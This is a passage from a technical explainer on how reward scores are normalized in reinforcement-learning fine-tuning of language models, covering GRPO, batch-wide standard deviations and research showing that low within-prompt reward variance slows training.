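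*GDPO* (2026) found the opposite when it trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, 0% of responses were correctly formatted, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy was slightly lower (29.3% against 30.2%). The paper's own method, which standardizes each reward separately before combining them, reached 81% correct formatting and 32.8% accuracy. A developer who adds several reward models' scores has a similar problem, because the reward with the largest scale can dominate the total without some normalization. If the scales were stable across prompts, however, fixed weights could balance the rewards within each prompt.

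### One standard deviation for the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's mean and then divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. REINFORCE++ uses batch-wide normalization, and one of its versions subtracts the group mean first. The division removes the reward model's overall scale, so the same β and learning rate can work for different reward models. It also keeps the relative scales of the prompts. A batch has many more scores than a group, so its standard deviation is much less noisy.

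In the example with scales of 0.5 and 2, the centered scores have a batch-wide standard deviation of 1.46. Dividing by this value at β = 1 gives gains of 0.17 and 2.74 in the original units and KL divergences of 0.06 and 0.94 nats. The average KL is 0.5 nats, the same as with group standard deviations, but the average gain in score is 1.46 instead of 1.25. The method allocates KL across prompts in proportion to s(x)², which gives the largest possible gain in score for that average KL, but its benefit depends on the assumption that scales reflect quality.

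If a developer subtracts the batch mean instead of the group means, the offsets remain in the advantages, and even the best response to a prompt with a low offset can get a negative advantage. The offsets also inflate the standard deviation by which the scores are divided. When 60% of the variance is between prompts, differences within prompts end up only 63% as large as they would be if each group were centered first.

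### Reward variance and the speed of training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model's scores vary little among the responses a policy is likely to produce, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. The lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount scales as the within-prompt variance, averaged over prompts, to the power −1/3. Dividing all scores by 10 therefore divides the variance by 100 and raises this bound 4.6-fold.

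To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. One was the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. Its within-prompt variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the reward models trained on preferences. True reward rose much more slowly when training on the squeezed version than when training on less accurate reward models.

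After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward. This negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. With longer training, true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

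Those experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other scores and doesn't divide by a standard deviation. Razin and colleagues state that their conclusions also apply to GRPO. GRPO's division should weaken the effect, though, because it cancels any factor that shrinks all of a prompt's scores equally. This is a reason to divide if the reward model is accurate but its scores are close together. But if the scores are close because the reward model can't distinguish the responses, dividing speeds up learning from noise.

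Comparing variances between reward models also requires a common unit, which the offsets can affect. Dividing each reward model's scores by their pooled standard deviation makes the average within-prompt variance equal to 1 minus the between-prompt share of variance. A reward model with large arbitrary offsets would then appear to train policies slowly, even though centering removes those offsets during training. Dividing by the root mean square of the within-prompt standard deviations would avoid this problem, but it would give every reward model the same average within-prompt variance.

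High variance doesn't guarantee good results either. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models on several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true reward didn't rise accordingly. The best reward model differed between language models, in line with their proof that a reward model can separate one policy's responses well but give another's nearly equal scores.
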